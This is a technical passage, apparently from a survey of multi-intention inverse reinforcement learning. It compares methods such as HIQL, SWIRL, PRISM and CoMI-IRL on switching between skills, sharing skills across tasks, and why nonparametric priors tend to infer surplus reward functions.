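The beta process lets one egg-cracking skill lead to stirring in one recording and to frying in another, but the model has to learn the order of skills separately from each recording. We could instead use one switching rule for all recordings and give it more information, such as whether a bowl or a frying pan is on the counter. A cook who has just cracked an egg can then go on to stir if there is a bowl, or fry if there is a pan. The model needs neither a second egg-cracking skill nor a separate matrix for each recording.

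In the earlier calculation, egg-cracking would have one row for bowls and one for pans, each with a single successor. With 20 exits per task, encoding the moves would take 6.1 nats, the same as with a row for each task, while a common row would take 29.4. The extra information can therefore replace separate matrices if it reveals the recipe.

### A rule that takes the state into account

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* presents hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), which uses the simplest rule, in which the next skill depends only on the current one. HIQL estimates the probability of moving from skill i to skill j by dividing the expected number of such moves in all the demonstrations by the expected number of moves out of i. These totals combine the cake and fried-egg demonstrations, so egg-cracking gets the same blurred row of transition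 probabilities as in the exact sharing argument.

HIQL's main attraction is a fast way to compute rewards. In a softmax policy, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their Q values, if we absorb τ into the reward. We can estimate the log-probabilities from the recorded actions and rearrange the equation for Q:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,b) + c(s)

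Here c(s) is one number per state, and the behaviour doesn't determine it. This is the same freedom that Cao and colleagues found. Solving these equations by least squares avoids the repeated planning that maximum entropy IRL requires and can be several orders of magnitude faster.

In HIQL's test world, a five-by-five grid, an agent heading for one corner has a 30% chance of changing its goal whenever it hits a barrier. HIQL predicted held-out actions better than dynamic IRL, a 2022 method by Ashwood and colleagues in which the weights on several rewards change smoothly over time. But HIQL also did better when both methods had only one reward, so some of its lead came from the way it computes rewards rather than from its model of switching.

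A single matrix can't represent a switch that happens only at barriers. In 2015, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, had already dealt with this by letting the next skill depend on the current state as well as the current skill. Their method can estimate a separate matrix for every state in the recordings. Alternatively, it can describe each state by features and learn how much each feature matters. With two skills, the probability of continuing with the first is then

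exp(ω·φ(s)) / (1 + exp(ω·φ(s)))

where φ(s) lists the features of the state and ω their weights. In one of their grid worlds, the first feature is 1 at a barrier and 0 elsewhere, and the second is always 1. The true weights are −11 and 12. At a barrier the exponent is 1, so the agent keeps going with probability 73%. Everywhere else the exponent is 12, and the agent almost never turns back. Nguyen and colleagues removed every recording that passed through one particular barrier square, and the learned rule was still very close to the truth there.

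The real data came from 59 taxis in Singapore driving between the same two places. The model found one reward for driving straight to the destination and another for detouring along certain roads. Switching between these goals could depend on the taxi's speed. A driver heading straight for the destination rarely changed goals at any speed, while a driver on a detour tended to keep to it at low speed and give it up at high speed. The version with features had four weights, whereas a separate matrix for each of the road network's 193 segments would have had 386 free probabilities.

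The model fit the taxi trips better than EM clustering, which allows only one reward per trip. The score covered all 59 trips, including those used to train the model, which favors the more flexible model. Still, EM clustering found two versions of driving straight to the destination and missed the detour.

All the drivers share one switching rule, so two drivers on the same road, at the same speed and with the same current goal, have the same probabilities for their next goal. A skill can therefore be followed by different skills in different tasks only if something in the state or features distinguishes the tasks. This is an inference from the model, as Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare tasks. The model would work for our cooks if only the bowl or only the pan were out, but not if both were always on the counter.

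Using a separate matrix for each state has a drawback similar to that of using one for each recording. If several kitchens count as different states, the model has to learn what follows egg-cracking separately in each. The version with features avoids this if one of the features is "there is a pan".

Putting the recipe into the state can undo some of the sharing. Nguyen and colleagues make each reward a weighted sum of features, so an egg-cracking reward need not depend on what else is on the counter. HIQL instead learns a separate reward value for each action in each state. Cracking an egg beside a bowl and cracking one beside a pan would have the same label but separate reward values, so data on one would help little in learning the reward for the other.

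### Remembering the last few states

A mouse that has just reached a water port and a mouse that has been sitting there for a minute are in the same place, but they may want different things. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, introduced a method called SWIRL, in which the reward can depend on the last L states. As in Nguyen and colleagues' model, the next skill depends on the current skill and state. Ke and colleagues compared four versions, two of which correspond to the earlier methods:

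| Version | Next skill depends on | Reward depends on | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-1 | Current skill | Current state | HIQL |
| I-2 | Current skill | Current and previous state | – |
| S-1 | Current skill and state | Current state | Nguyen and colleagues |
| S-2 | Current skill and state | Current and previous state | – |

They first simulated an agent that alternated between going home and visiting a water port. The port gave water once per visit, so the agent earned a reward for arriving from elsewhere or for leaving, but not for staying. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. S-1 and S-2 both labelled the steps of new recordings well, while I-1 and I-2 did worse and varied more between runs. The simulated agent followed the kind of rules S-2 assumes, so S-2's success mostly confirms that the fitting procedure works.

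Ke and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of ten thirsty mice that ran freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. A port at one end node gave water at most once every 90 seconds. They cut the recordings into 238 pieces of 500 steps, fitted three skills to 80% of them and tested predictions on the rest. State-dependent switching and the memory of one earlier state both improved prediction. The three skills were seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring skill, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense when the port won't give more water for a while.

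A longer memory doesn't always help. For mice wandering in an empty arena, where each step was a short movement such as grooming or sniffing, state-dependent switching still improved prediction, but adding memory of the previous movement made it worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they merged repeated movements when preparing the data, which left uneven gaps in time between steps.

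The window of past states in SWIRL affects the rewards and the actions, but not the choice of the next skill. If the counter always looks the same, SWIRL can't use the last egg to predict what the cook will do with this one. We could make the choice of skill depend on the window too, but the window would have to be long. If cracking an egg takes ten steps, the window has to cover eleven states to reach the last moment of stirring or frying. With only ten possible states, there are 10¹¹ such histories, although most would never occur.

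*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also allows the rewards to change gradually with experience. Mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives. In a second group, which was learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as the mice learned. A model with fixed rewards might represent the early and late versions of one goal as two skills, which would be another source of duplicate skills.

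### A network in place of the matrix

Sheng and colleagues replaced the transition matrix with a recurrent neural network in their Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model (PRISM). A recurrent network processes a recording one step at a time. It carries forward a list of numbers, 128 in this case, which summarises the steps so far, so nobody has to choose the length of a window. At each step t, the network outputs a weight fₜ(k) for every skill k, and the weights add up to 1. The model combines them with the softmax policies to get the probability that skill k was in use:

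P(zₜ = k) = fₜ(k) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σ fₜ(j) πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ)

This is the same use of Bayes' rule as before, with the network's weights in place of a row of the matrix.

To learn the network and the rewards together, Sheng and colleagues use expectation-maximisation. They prove that the learning problem splits exactly into separate parts. The reason is that the model multiplies a skill's weight by the probability of the action under that skill, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

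Σ Σ P(zₜ = k) log fₜ(k) + Σ Σ P(zₜ = k) log πₖ(aₜ|sₜ)

where the sums run over skills and steps. The first term contains only the network and the second only the rewards. No reward appears in another skill's part of the second term either. Each round therefore has three stages:

1. Compute the probability of each skill at each step from the current network and rewards.
2. Train the network to predict those probabilities.
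3. Refit each reward to all the steps, weighted by the probability of its skill, with the fast method from HIQL.

HIQL and Nguyen and colleagues' method split their learning problems in much the same way. Unlike them, PRISM treats each step's skill as independent of the others, given the network's outputs. The first stage therefore takes time proportional to K per step instead of K², where K is the number of skills. This hardly matters in the labyrinth, where the first stage takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in a round.

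The drawback of this independence is that PRISM's recurrent network only carries information forward, while HIQL also uses later steps to revise the labels of earlier ones. If a driver moves left and it becomes clear three steps later that the aim was to hit a car, HIQL can relabel the first move, but PRISM can't.

For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues also added two penalties on rapid changes in the network's output. The exact split doesn't cover these penalties, which they describe as regularisers and not as part of the probability model.

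### Frustration at the barriers

To test whether the network could use a long history, Sheng and colleagues changed the rule in the barrier grid. A hidden counter now records how many barriers the agent has reached since it last switched goals. The chance of switching is 15% at the first barrier and rises by 15 percentage points at each one after that, up to 90%. Neither a matrix nor a rule that uses only the current state can represent this rule.

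The network's predictions followed the counter in the example they show, with a sharp switch after several barriers. They also measured how much value an agent would lose by acting on the inferred rewards:

| Method | Value lost, heading for the goal | Value lost, giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One reward, fitted with HIQL's method | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

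Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the smallest loss for both goals, but their own figures show that a single reward did better for the first. PRISM's advantage over HIQL is also modest compared with the variation between runs. An average switching probability seems to have been enough to recover most of the reward information, even though it does not match the actual switching rule.

On the mouse labyrinth, PRISM with three skills found the same three goals as SWIRL, using the same 238 recordings. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for the S-2 version of SWIRL, which makes each recorded action about 8% more probable on average. But S-2 wasn't the strongest version of SWIRL to compare with, because Ke and colleagues had found that versions remembering three or four states predicted the mice's behaviour better.

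### Scoring an action that is already in the input

At each step, PRISM's network receives the current state and action. This is reasonable for working out which goal explains a recorded step, because the action is evidence about the goal, but it is a problem for predicting the action, because the input already includes that action.

Suppose a mouse on square 3 steps left or right at random. The best forecast made before the step gives each direction a probability of 50%, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69. But if the network gives all its weight to seeking water whenever the mouse steps left, and all its weight to the nest whenever it steps right, then with τ at 10 the chosen skill's policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.847 either way. The average score rises to −0.17, although nobody could use this model to predict the next step, and the probabilities of left and right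 add up to 1.69 instead of 1.

Training can push the network in this direction. Suppose it starts with equal weights. After a step left from square 3, Bayes' rule gives seeking water a probability of 85%, and the network learns to output 85% for that step. In the next round, Bayes' rule combines this 85% with the same action and gets 97%, and the round after that gives 99%, because the model has now counted the same evidence three times. This assumes that the network can match its targets perfectly. The penalties on rapid changes would also limit this effect in the labyrinth, but Sheng and colleagues set them to zero in their other experiments.

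This may have affected the reported scores, depending on how Sheng and colleagues computed them, but the paper doesn't give the formula. The obvious choice would be to multiply each skill's weight by its probability for the action and add up the results, as in the example. SWIRL's score doesn't have this problem. Ke and colleagues compute it with a forward pass through the recording, so the skill probabilities used to score each action depend only on earlier steps.

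A small correction would be enough to remove PRISM's lead. If the scores for all the possible actions added up to about 1.08 on average, instead of 1, correcting for this would lower PRISM's −0.65 to −0.73. The excess in the corridor example was much larger.

Some evidence suggests that the lead is real. Sheng and colleagues mention an early variant whose skill probabilities depend on the previous skill and the previous step's input, which would keep the current action out. They say it reached a comparable log-likelihood but give no figure. They also tried a different network, a transformer, which scored −0.87 in the labyrinth, the same as a model with one reward, so having the action in the input doesn't guarantee a high score.

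The simplest check would be to give the network the current state and the previous action, then rerun the comparison. The exact split would still hold, and the scores would be proper predictions. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of the difference between −0.65 and −0.73 comes from a better model of the mice's behaviour.

The approach may still suit shared skills despite the problem with the scores. With a network that has memory, the same egg-cracking skill could lead to stirring for one cook and frying for another, because the network receives the steps that followed the last egg. This too is an inference from the model. Neither the grid nor the labyrinth tests it, because each has a single process for switching goals.

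### Grasping and carrying in different scenes

Sheng and colleagues took their most varied recordings from BridgeData V2, in which people control a robot arm in many scenes. PRISM needs a finite set of states and actions, so they sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups and the arm's movements into 32. With four skills, the model divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The boundaries between skills were consistent across objects and surroundings.

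This doesn't show that the tasks share reward functions, although it looks like reuse of skills between tasks. A typical recording visits only about eight of the 2,048 image groups, and PRISM, like HIQL, has a separate reward value for each action in each state, so two scenes that look different may share the label "grasp" without sharing much of its reward. The labels could also come partly from the movements themselves. If a closing gripper is in the network's input, the network can label the step a grasp without learning anything about the goal. Sheng and colleagues didn't test whether a reward learned in one scene works in another.

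The score on these recordings improved with more skills, from −1.81 with two to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six. Beyond four, the extra skills mostly captured brief adjustments of the gripper. The improvement may reflect a real feature of the data, but a network that receives the action would also benefit from more skills, because each skill could specialise in a few movements.

### A code for the task

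*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) represents the recipe explicitly, whereas a network with memory has to infer it indirectly. Each demonstration has a task code c that stays the same throughout, and the next skill depends on the current skill, the state and c. Egg-cracking can then lead to stirring under one code and to frying under another.

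A task code also lets the model pool what it learns about the order of skills from recordings of the same recipe. Suppose each recording visits a skill twice and there are two possible successors. Learning a separate row for that skill takes ln 3, or 1.1 nats per recording, under the earlier uniform prior. Identifying which of two equally common recipes the recording shows takes ln 2, or 0.7 nats. If the recipe determines what follows three different skills, the separate rows take 3.3 nats, while the code still takes 0.7. The model must also learn the rows for each recipe, but only once. A single clue about the recipe then helps to predict what follows each of the three skills.

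The demonstrations have no task labels, so one network infers the code from the whole recording and another infers the skill at each step. Chen and colleagues reward the model when the first network can recover the code from the model's behaviour, which keeps the model from ignoring the code. They add a similar incentive for the skills.

The rewards come from adversarial IRL, in which two parts of the model compete. A learner tries to imitate the demonstrations, and a discriminator tries to tell the imitations from the originals. For each action, the discriminator computes

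D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the learner's probability for that action and f is a score that the discriminator learns. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. When the imitation is perfect, f serves as the recovered reward function. Chen and colleagues extend this by treating the choice of the next skill as part of the action and the current skill as part of the state.

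One of their tests suits our question better than any of the earlier ones. In a simulated kitchen there are seven subtasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Each task consists of four of them in a particular order, and there are 24 such tasks. The same subtask can therefore have different successors. The other tests involve simulated robots that have to reach particular speeds or places in stages. These are the average rewards, with and without the task code:

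| Test | Demonstrator | With task code | Without task code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, different speeds | 377 | 293 | 127 |
| Walking robot, different body masses | 400 | 358 | 225 |
| Four-legged robot, different destinations | 1,593 | 1,531 | 534 |
| Kitchen, 24 sequences | 400 | 353 | 84 |

The drop is proportionally largest in the kitchen, where the order of the subtasks distinguishes the tasks. But without the code, the learner also isn't told which of the 24 sequences to carry out, so it was bound to do badly. The results show that task information is valuable, but Chen and colleagues didn't count duplicated skills, so we can't tell whether the version without the code had any.

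A simpler experiment comes closer. They recorded an agent travelling to 100 different places by moving only horizontally or vertically. The model learned four skills, one for each direction, and used the same four for all the destinations they show. After using the single skill for going up, the agent can therefore go left or right depending on the task. The four skills also sped up learning in two new mazes.

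Even here, tasks that use the same skill label may not fully share the skill. In the general model, the actions within a skill can also depend on the task code, so the single label "crack an egg" could cover one behaviour in cake recordings and another in fried-egg recordings. The recovered reward also depends on both the skill and the task, so we don't get one reward function per skill that we could reuse in another recipe. Removing the task code from the low-level policy and the reward, while keeping it in the choice of the next skill, would enforce the sharing we want.

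### Sharing pieces of reward

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, avoid the question of which skill comes next by letting several pieces of behaviour, which they call motifs, be active at once. For example, a mouse grooming its side might combine a grooming motif with a turning motif.

The motifs come from the environment dynamics. The method looks for a list of numbers φ(s,a) for each state and action such that

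T(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′) q(s′)

where μ is another list of numbers, one list for each next state, and q is a fixed distribution over states. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same motifs, then so is Q, because Q consists of the reward plus an average of future values under T. Each task therefore needs only its own list of weights u:

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·u

The method learns one set of motifs for all the tasks, then fits u separately to the behaviour in each. In a three-by-three grid with nine destinations, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones.

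Sharing is automatic in this model, since T is the same whatever the agent wants. But a motif isn't a skill in our sense, because it need not correspond to any goal. In the mouse labyrinth, Wang and colleagues first used an earlier algorithm to divide the recordings into seeking water, going home and exploring, then treated these as three tasks. Although the model allowed the tasks to share motifs, most motifs mattered mainly for one task.

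Wang and colleagues tested reuse more directly with recordings of macaques drawing on a touchscreen. In the original experiment, monkeys that had practised simple shapes reused strokes they already knew when copying new, more complicated figures. Wang and colleagues grouped the practised strokes into 19 clusters, using the average motif values along each stroke. Of the strokes in the new figures, 86.9% closely matched one of the clusters, compared with 90.3% for a method that had labels for the strokes. An untrained version of the model did much worse.

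This is good evidence that the model can recognise a familiar movement in a new task. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the experiment compared the shapes of strokes and didn't recover a reward function for each one. Two people can draw the same line for different reasons, and a method based on movements would group their strokes together.

### Room for a copy

Most of these methods require the user to fix the number of skills, which the nonparametric priors did not. Nguyen and colleagues list handling an unknown number of rewards as future work. The HIQL paper argues that fixing the number lets researchers choose how finely to divide an animal's intentions, depending on what they want to study. Wang and colleagues instead fix the number of motifs, and they choose a large number to cover as many possible motifs as they can, since computation grows only linearly with it.

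Fixing the number of skills can prevent duplicates, but it doesn't remove the reason for them. Suppose we allow three skills for the egg recipes and use a common matrix. If the model uses them for cracking, stirring and frying, none is left for a second egg-cracking skill, so the egg-cracking row still mixes the recipes. If we allow a fourth skill, the model can use it as a copy of egg-cracking, which raises the probability of each later move out of egg-cracking from about a half to nearly 1. A researcher who chose the number of skills that best predicted new recordings would therefore choose four.

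Something similar may have happened with real recordings. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed a third reward for the taxis, two of the three were similar. When Ke and colleagues allowed a fourth skill in the labyrinth, the model mainly split exploring into two skills with similar rewards. In both models, the switching rule could depend on the current state but was the same for every recording. Neither paper reports whether the two similar skills were followed by different skills, so the surplus skills could also have come from small differences in behaviour.

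## How many reward functions the data can reveal

Some methods have the user choose the number of reward functions, while others infer it from the demonstrations. If the inferred number matched the number of goals, we could use it to find out how many goals a mouse has. We can test whether the two match in cases where researchers built or trained the demonstrators and so knew how many goals the demonstrators had.

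The table below includes CoMI-IRL, which Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert introduced in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. CoMI-IRL groups recordings by behaviour before inferring rewards. Ranchod ran the highway and quadcopter simulations twice, so each has two figures.

| Method and test | True number | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim, highway | 3 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
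| Choi and Kim, *Mario* | 4 | 5 |
| Michini and How, subgoals in turn | 3 | 3 |
| Michini and How, loop | 4 | 4 |
| Surana and Srivastava's switched model, city | 3 | 3 |
| NPBRS, highway | 3 | 7.8 and 9.5 |
| NPBRS, quadcopter | 3 | 8.2 and 6.0 |
| NPBRS, boat | 3 | 12.0 |
| NPBRS, robot arm | 5 | 15.4 |
| CoMI-IRL, pushing arm | 6 | 6 |
| CoMI-IRL, reaching arm | 6 | 12 |

The number of reward functions a method finds tends to be right when the goals lead to very different behaviour and the model describes that behaviour well. Michini and How's demonstrator, for example, followed exactly the kind of subgoals that their model assumes. But even a correct number can be weak evidence that the data revealed it. If α was 1 in Choi and Kim's highway test, the restaurant process prior alone gives an average of 2.8 clusters for nine drives, however the drivers behave.

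The number of reward functions a method finds can also be too low. When Mone and colleagues ran a subgoal method from Michini and colleagues on the reaching arm, it found one component for six targets. They used the fast version, which compares each action with a simple controller, because full planning would have taken about 50 hours per iteration.

Surplus rewards are more common, and they can arise in at least three ways.

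### Two rewards for one behaviour

The thirsty mouse and the mouse that merely dislikes stepping right behave identically in the corridor. Suppose a sampler has put some of the thirsty mouse's journeys in a cluster with a reward for water and the rest in one with a penalty for stepping right. Every journey has the same probability under both rewards, so the recordings give no reason to prefer either cluster. If the sampler reassigns one journey at a time, it is as likely to move a journey from the first cluster to the second as the other way round, so the surplus cluster disappears only when it happens to empty.

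Ranchod attributed NPBRS's surplus skills to this kind of ambiguity. Counting distinct policies instead of distinct reward functions would remove such copies. It could also remove real differences, because the two mice behave differently as soon as we join the ends of the corridor to form a ring.

### Extra clusters that more data doesn't remove

A Dirichlet process can produce extra clusters even if each behaviour has only one possible reward. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves, with α = 1, to data from a single bell curve. They proved that the posterior probability of exactly one cluster goes to zero as the data grow.

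The restaurant process helps to explain why. With α = 1, the prior probability that n customers all share one table is 1/n. The probability that a given customer sits alone and the others share a table is 1/(n(n − 1)). Any of the n customers could be the one sitting alone, so the total probability of such seatings is 1/(n − 1), slightly more than for a single table.

One might expect the data to correct this, but they don't. Suppose every recording shows a thirsty mouse taking three steps from square 4, with τ at 10. It goes straight to the water in 61% of recordings. A new table, whose reward is equally likely to be for water or for the nest, gives the straight journey a probability of only 31%. Moving a straight journey to its own table therefore makes it about half as probable. Journeys with a slip, however, become 1.8 times as probable on average. If we weight these two figures by how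 often each kind of journey occurs, we get

0.61 × 0.50 + 0.39 × 1.77 = 1

The average is always 1, whatever rewards might be drawn for the new table, because the probabilities of all possible journeys add up to 1. So "one cluster" and "one cluster plus one separate recording" stay about equally probable, whether there are a hundred recordings or a million. Seatings that set two or more recordings aside make a single cluster even less probable.

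In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved more generally that if the data come from a finite mixture, the posterior doesn't settle on the true number of components. The theorem assumes that α stays fixed, and it covers many kinds of component, including bell curves and nearly all discrete distributions. Choi and Kim's model seems to be covered if α is fixed, because the softmax gives every journey some probability under every reward. The theorem is about mixtures, so it doesn't directly cover the HDP-HMM or the beta process.

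Capping the number of clusters doesn't necessarily help. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the inconsistency result to several other priors, including finite versions of the Dirichlet process with more components than needed. It also shows that merging and discarding small clusters after sampling can recover the true number.

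Another possible remedy is to infer α along with everything else, though Miller and Harrison conjectured that the problem could still occur. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which it doesn't. With a suitable prior on α, the posterior for α shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and the number of clusters converges to the true number, whereas a fixed α fails in the same setting. But the general proof requires components that cover limited ranges and don't overlap. It doesn't apply to softmax policies, which always overlap because even a thirsty mouse sometimes walks to the nest.

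The extra clusters may not matter much in practice. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) studies mixtures with a fixed α and components that differ only in location. In that setting, the number of clusters grows with the logarithm of the sample size n when α is large enough, but the share of the data outside the K main clusters shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n, where K is the true number of clusters. With 10,000 observations, that rate suggests a share of around 1%. Cluster sizes are therefore more informative than the number of clusters. In the *Mario* experiment, the sampler split the enemy killer's three games between two clusters, so one cluster had a single game. That split is consistent with this effect, but the player may also have played one game differently.

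A wrong model of the components can cause larger errors. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) tested Dirichlet process mixtures at ordinary sample sizes. The mixtures produced only slightly too many clusters when the model of each cluster was correct, but sometimes far too many when it was wrong. Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of components, which removes the theoretical problem for a correct model but not for a wrong one.

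IRL models are always somewhat wrong about how people and mice behave. In the earlier example of Michini's car, overestimating the driver's reliability made the model infer separate subgoals from small wobbles.

### One goal, two elbows

An agent can also pursue a single goal in several ways. CoMI-IRL gives a clear example because it looks for differences in behaviour directly.

CoMI-IRL first trains a transformer, a kind of neural network, to turn each recording into a list of 32 numbers. The transformer processes each recording twice, with different random parts switched off, and learns to make the two lists similar to each other but different from those of other recordings. It also learns to match each recording with short segments taken from it. CoMI-IRL then links recordings that have similar lists and looks for groups among the linked recordings, without the user supplying the number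 of goals. Finally, it runs single-goal IRL on each group.

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. They trained a separate policy for each goal and recorded each policy 100 times. One robot was a two-jointed arm that had to bring its tip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. For the first target, the average elbow angle was −0.92 radians in one group and 1.96 in the other.

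Mone and colleagues scored the groups using normalised mutual information, which measures how closely two sets of labels correspond and is 1 for a perfect match. CoMI-IRL scored 0.84 on the reaching arm. Dividing each of six goals exactly in half, with no other errors, would also give 0.84, so the whole shortfall could come from splitting goals by elbow position rather than from mixing recordings of different goals.

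They compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, which needs to know the number of goals K and the correct labels for 1% of the recordings:

| Robot | True number | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 6 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pushing arm | 6 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| One-legged hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
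| Running robot | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every robot when K was correct. The drop at other values is partly due to the score, because a model that spread three behaviours evenly over twelve codes without mistakes would still score only 0.61. Mone and colleagues also changed the labels along with K, removing the labels for half the goals when K was too small and duplicating labels when it was too large. The pushing arm and the hopper were easy cases, since a standard clustering algorithm applied to the raw recordings also scored 1.00 on them with the right K.

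The right number of reward functions for the reaching arm depends on what counts as one. Mone and colleagues let a reward function cover both the task and the way of carrying it out, so by their definition twelve is a real finding. It is also useful in practice, because a user can choose the elbow-up policy if there is an obstacle below, which Ess-InfoGAIL's policies didn't allow. But Ranchod counts all ways of catching a ball as one skill, and by that standard the answer would be six.

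Clustering by behaviour can't by itself show that two groups share a goal. CoMI-IRL separates the two groups because their movements differ, even though they share a target. A method that clusters by reward has a better chance of grouping them together. A single reward for being close to the target could explain both bends, because once the elbow has started to bend one way, continuing is usually the quickest route. Only the start of the movement is uncertain, and encoding it takes at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, per recording if both bends are equally common. Two clusters need the same 0.7 nats to specify which cluster each recording belongs to, plus a second reward function.

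Once CoMI-IRL has separated the groups, IRL can make them look more different than they are. A reward learned only from elbow-up recordings tends to penalise bending the elbow down, although the true reward depends only on the distance to the target. Mone and colleagues got closer to the true reward by taking the higher of the two inferred rewards in each situation, but this requires knowing which groups belong together. They suggest that future work look for such relationships before running IRL.

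The number of groups also depended on when the recordings arrived. CoMI-IRL found three groups for both the hopper and the running robot when it had all three behaviours from the start. When Mone and colleagues withheld one behaviour and added it later, CoMI-IRL found four or five.

### When two goals look like three

Some doubts about the number of goals don't depend on the method. Suppose we record many mice, each with one fixed goal, and put the mouse back on square 3 after every step. One explanation of the recordings is that half the mice are thirsty and half want their nest, and that all of them step the right way 90% of the time. Another is that there are three kinds of mouse: 32% always go left, 32% always go right, and 36% have no preference. These are the percentages of mice that each explanation predicts:

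| Steps to the left | Two kinds, 3 steps each | Three kinds, 3 steps each | Two kinds, 4 steps each | Three kinds, 4 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 14.8 | 9.0 |
| 4 | – | – | 32.8 | 34.3 |

With three steps per mouse, we couldn't tell which explanation is right even if we recorded a million mice. With four, about 45 mice would usually be enough to favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1, if there really are two kinds. If no kind is perfectly reliable, ruling out every alternative to K kinds in this setup takes 2K steps per mouse, however many mice we record.

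The same limit applies to mixtures of Markov decision processes, in which each demonstration follows its own reward in a common environment. Demonstrations that visit many states provide more evidence about the rewards than repeated steps from one state. But if the agent can switch goals partway through a demonstration, we also have to infer when it switched, which leaves less evidence about the reward in each stretch.

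Even if the recordings are long enough to reveal every policy, each policy leaves one number per state of its reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues proved that a single reward can be determined up to a constant if we also observe its policy under a second, sufficiently different environment or discount factor. Two experts with sufficiently different discount factors would therefore be enough, provided we know that they share a reward.

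With several unlabelled goals, we also have to match each policy in the second environment to the policy for the same goal in the first. The policies can help us do this. In the corridor, a policy supplies five independent probabilities, so two environments supply ten, while a reward has nine values apart from the constant. A wrong pairing would therefore have to satisfy one extra equation by chance. With three actions per square there would be six extra equations, which would make wrong pairings easier to detect. This works cleanly only if we know the policies exactly, because with estimated policies one extra equation gives only weak evidence.

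A new environment could also help us interpret the elbow's upward bend. If we blocked that bend and the demonstrator reached the same target with its elbow down, the upward bend would be at most a weak preference.

The difficulty also affects reward models trained on human preferences. Developers often ask many people which of two answers they prefer, pool the choices and fit one reward function. An even split may mean that two groups have opposite tastes, or that everyone is indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, responses that don't fit a forced choice between two options, or both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that the preferences of different groups may be impossible to separate from two-way comparisons without further structure.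 They propose richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons.

### Scores that ignore copies

A surplus reward looks more or less serious depending on the measure. Held-out likelihood is the probability a model assigns to new recordings. Segmentation accuracy compares the inferred labels with the true ones. Return is how much true reward an agent receives by acting on the inferred rewards. Researchers can also compare the reward functions directly, as Mone and colleagues did with EPIC, a distance from 0 to 1 that ignores some differences that don't affect which policy is best.

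Snoswell and colleagues proposed the generalised expected value difference (GEVD) for comparing sets of rewards. It pairs true rewards with inferred ones and can divide a reward's share among several pairs, so it can compare three true rewards with five inferred ones. Each pair is scored by its expected value difference, the measure that Choi and Kim used, and GEVD is the lowest total score that any pairing can achieve.

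But if a model splits one true reward into two copies, GEVD can pair both with the original at no cost. Suppose a model recovers six equally common goals perfectly, then divides the recordings of each goal evenly between two identical rewards:

| Measure | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Return | 100% | 100% |
| GEVD | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, if several skills can match one goal | 100% | 100% |
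| Accuracy, if only one skill can match each goal | 100% | 50% |
| Normalised mutual information | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The two kinds of accuracy differ only in how they match inferred skills to goals. Ranchod let several skills share a letter, so duplicate skills didn't count as errors. The error measure for Surana and Srivastava's model in the simulated city used the best matching of inferred skills to true ones, which counts duplicates as errors if each goal can have only one match.

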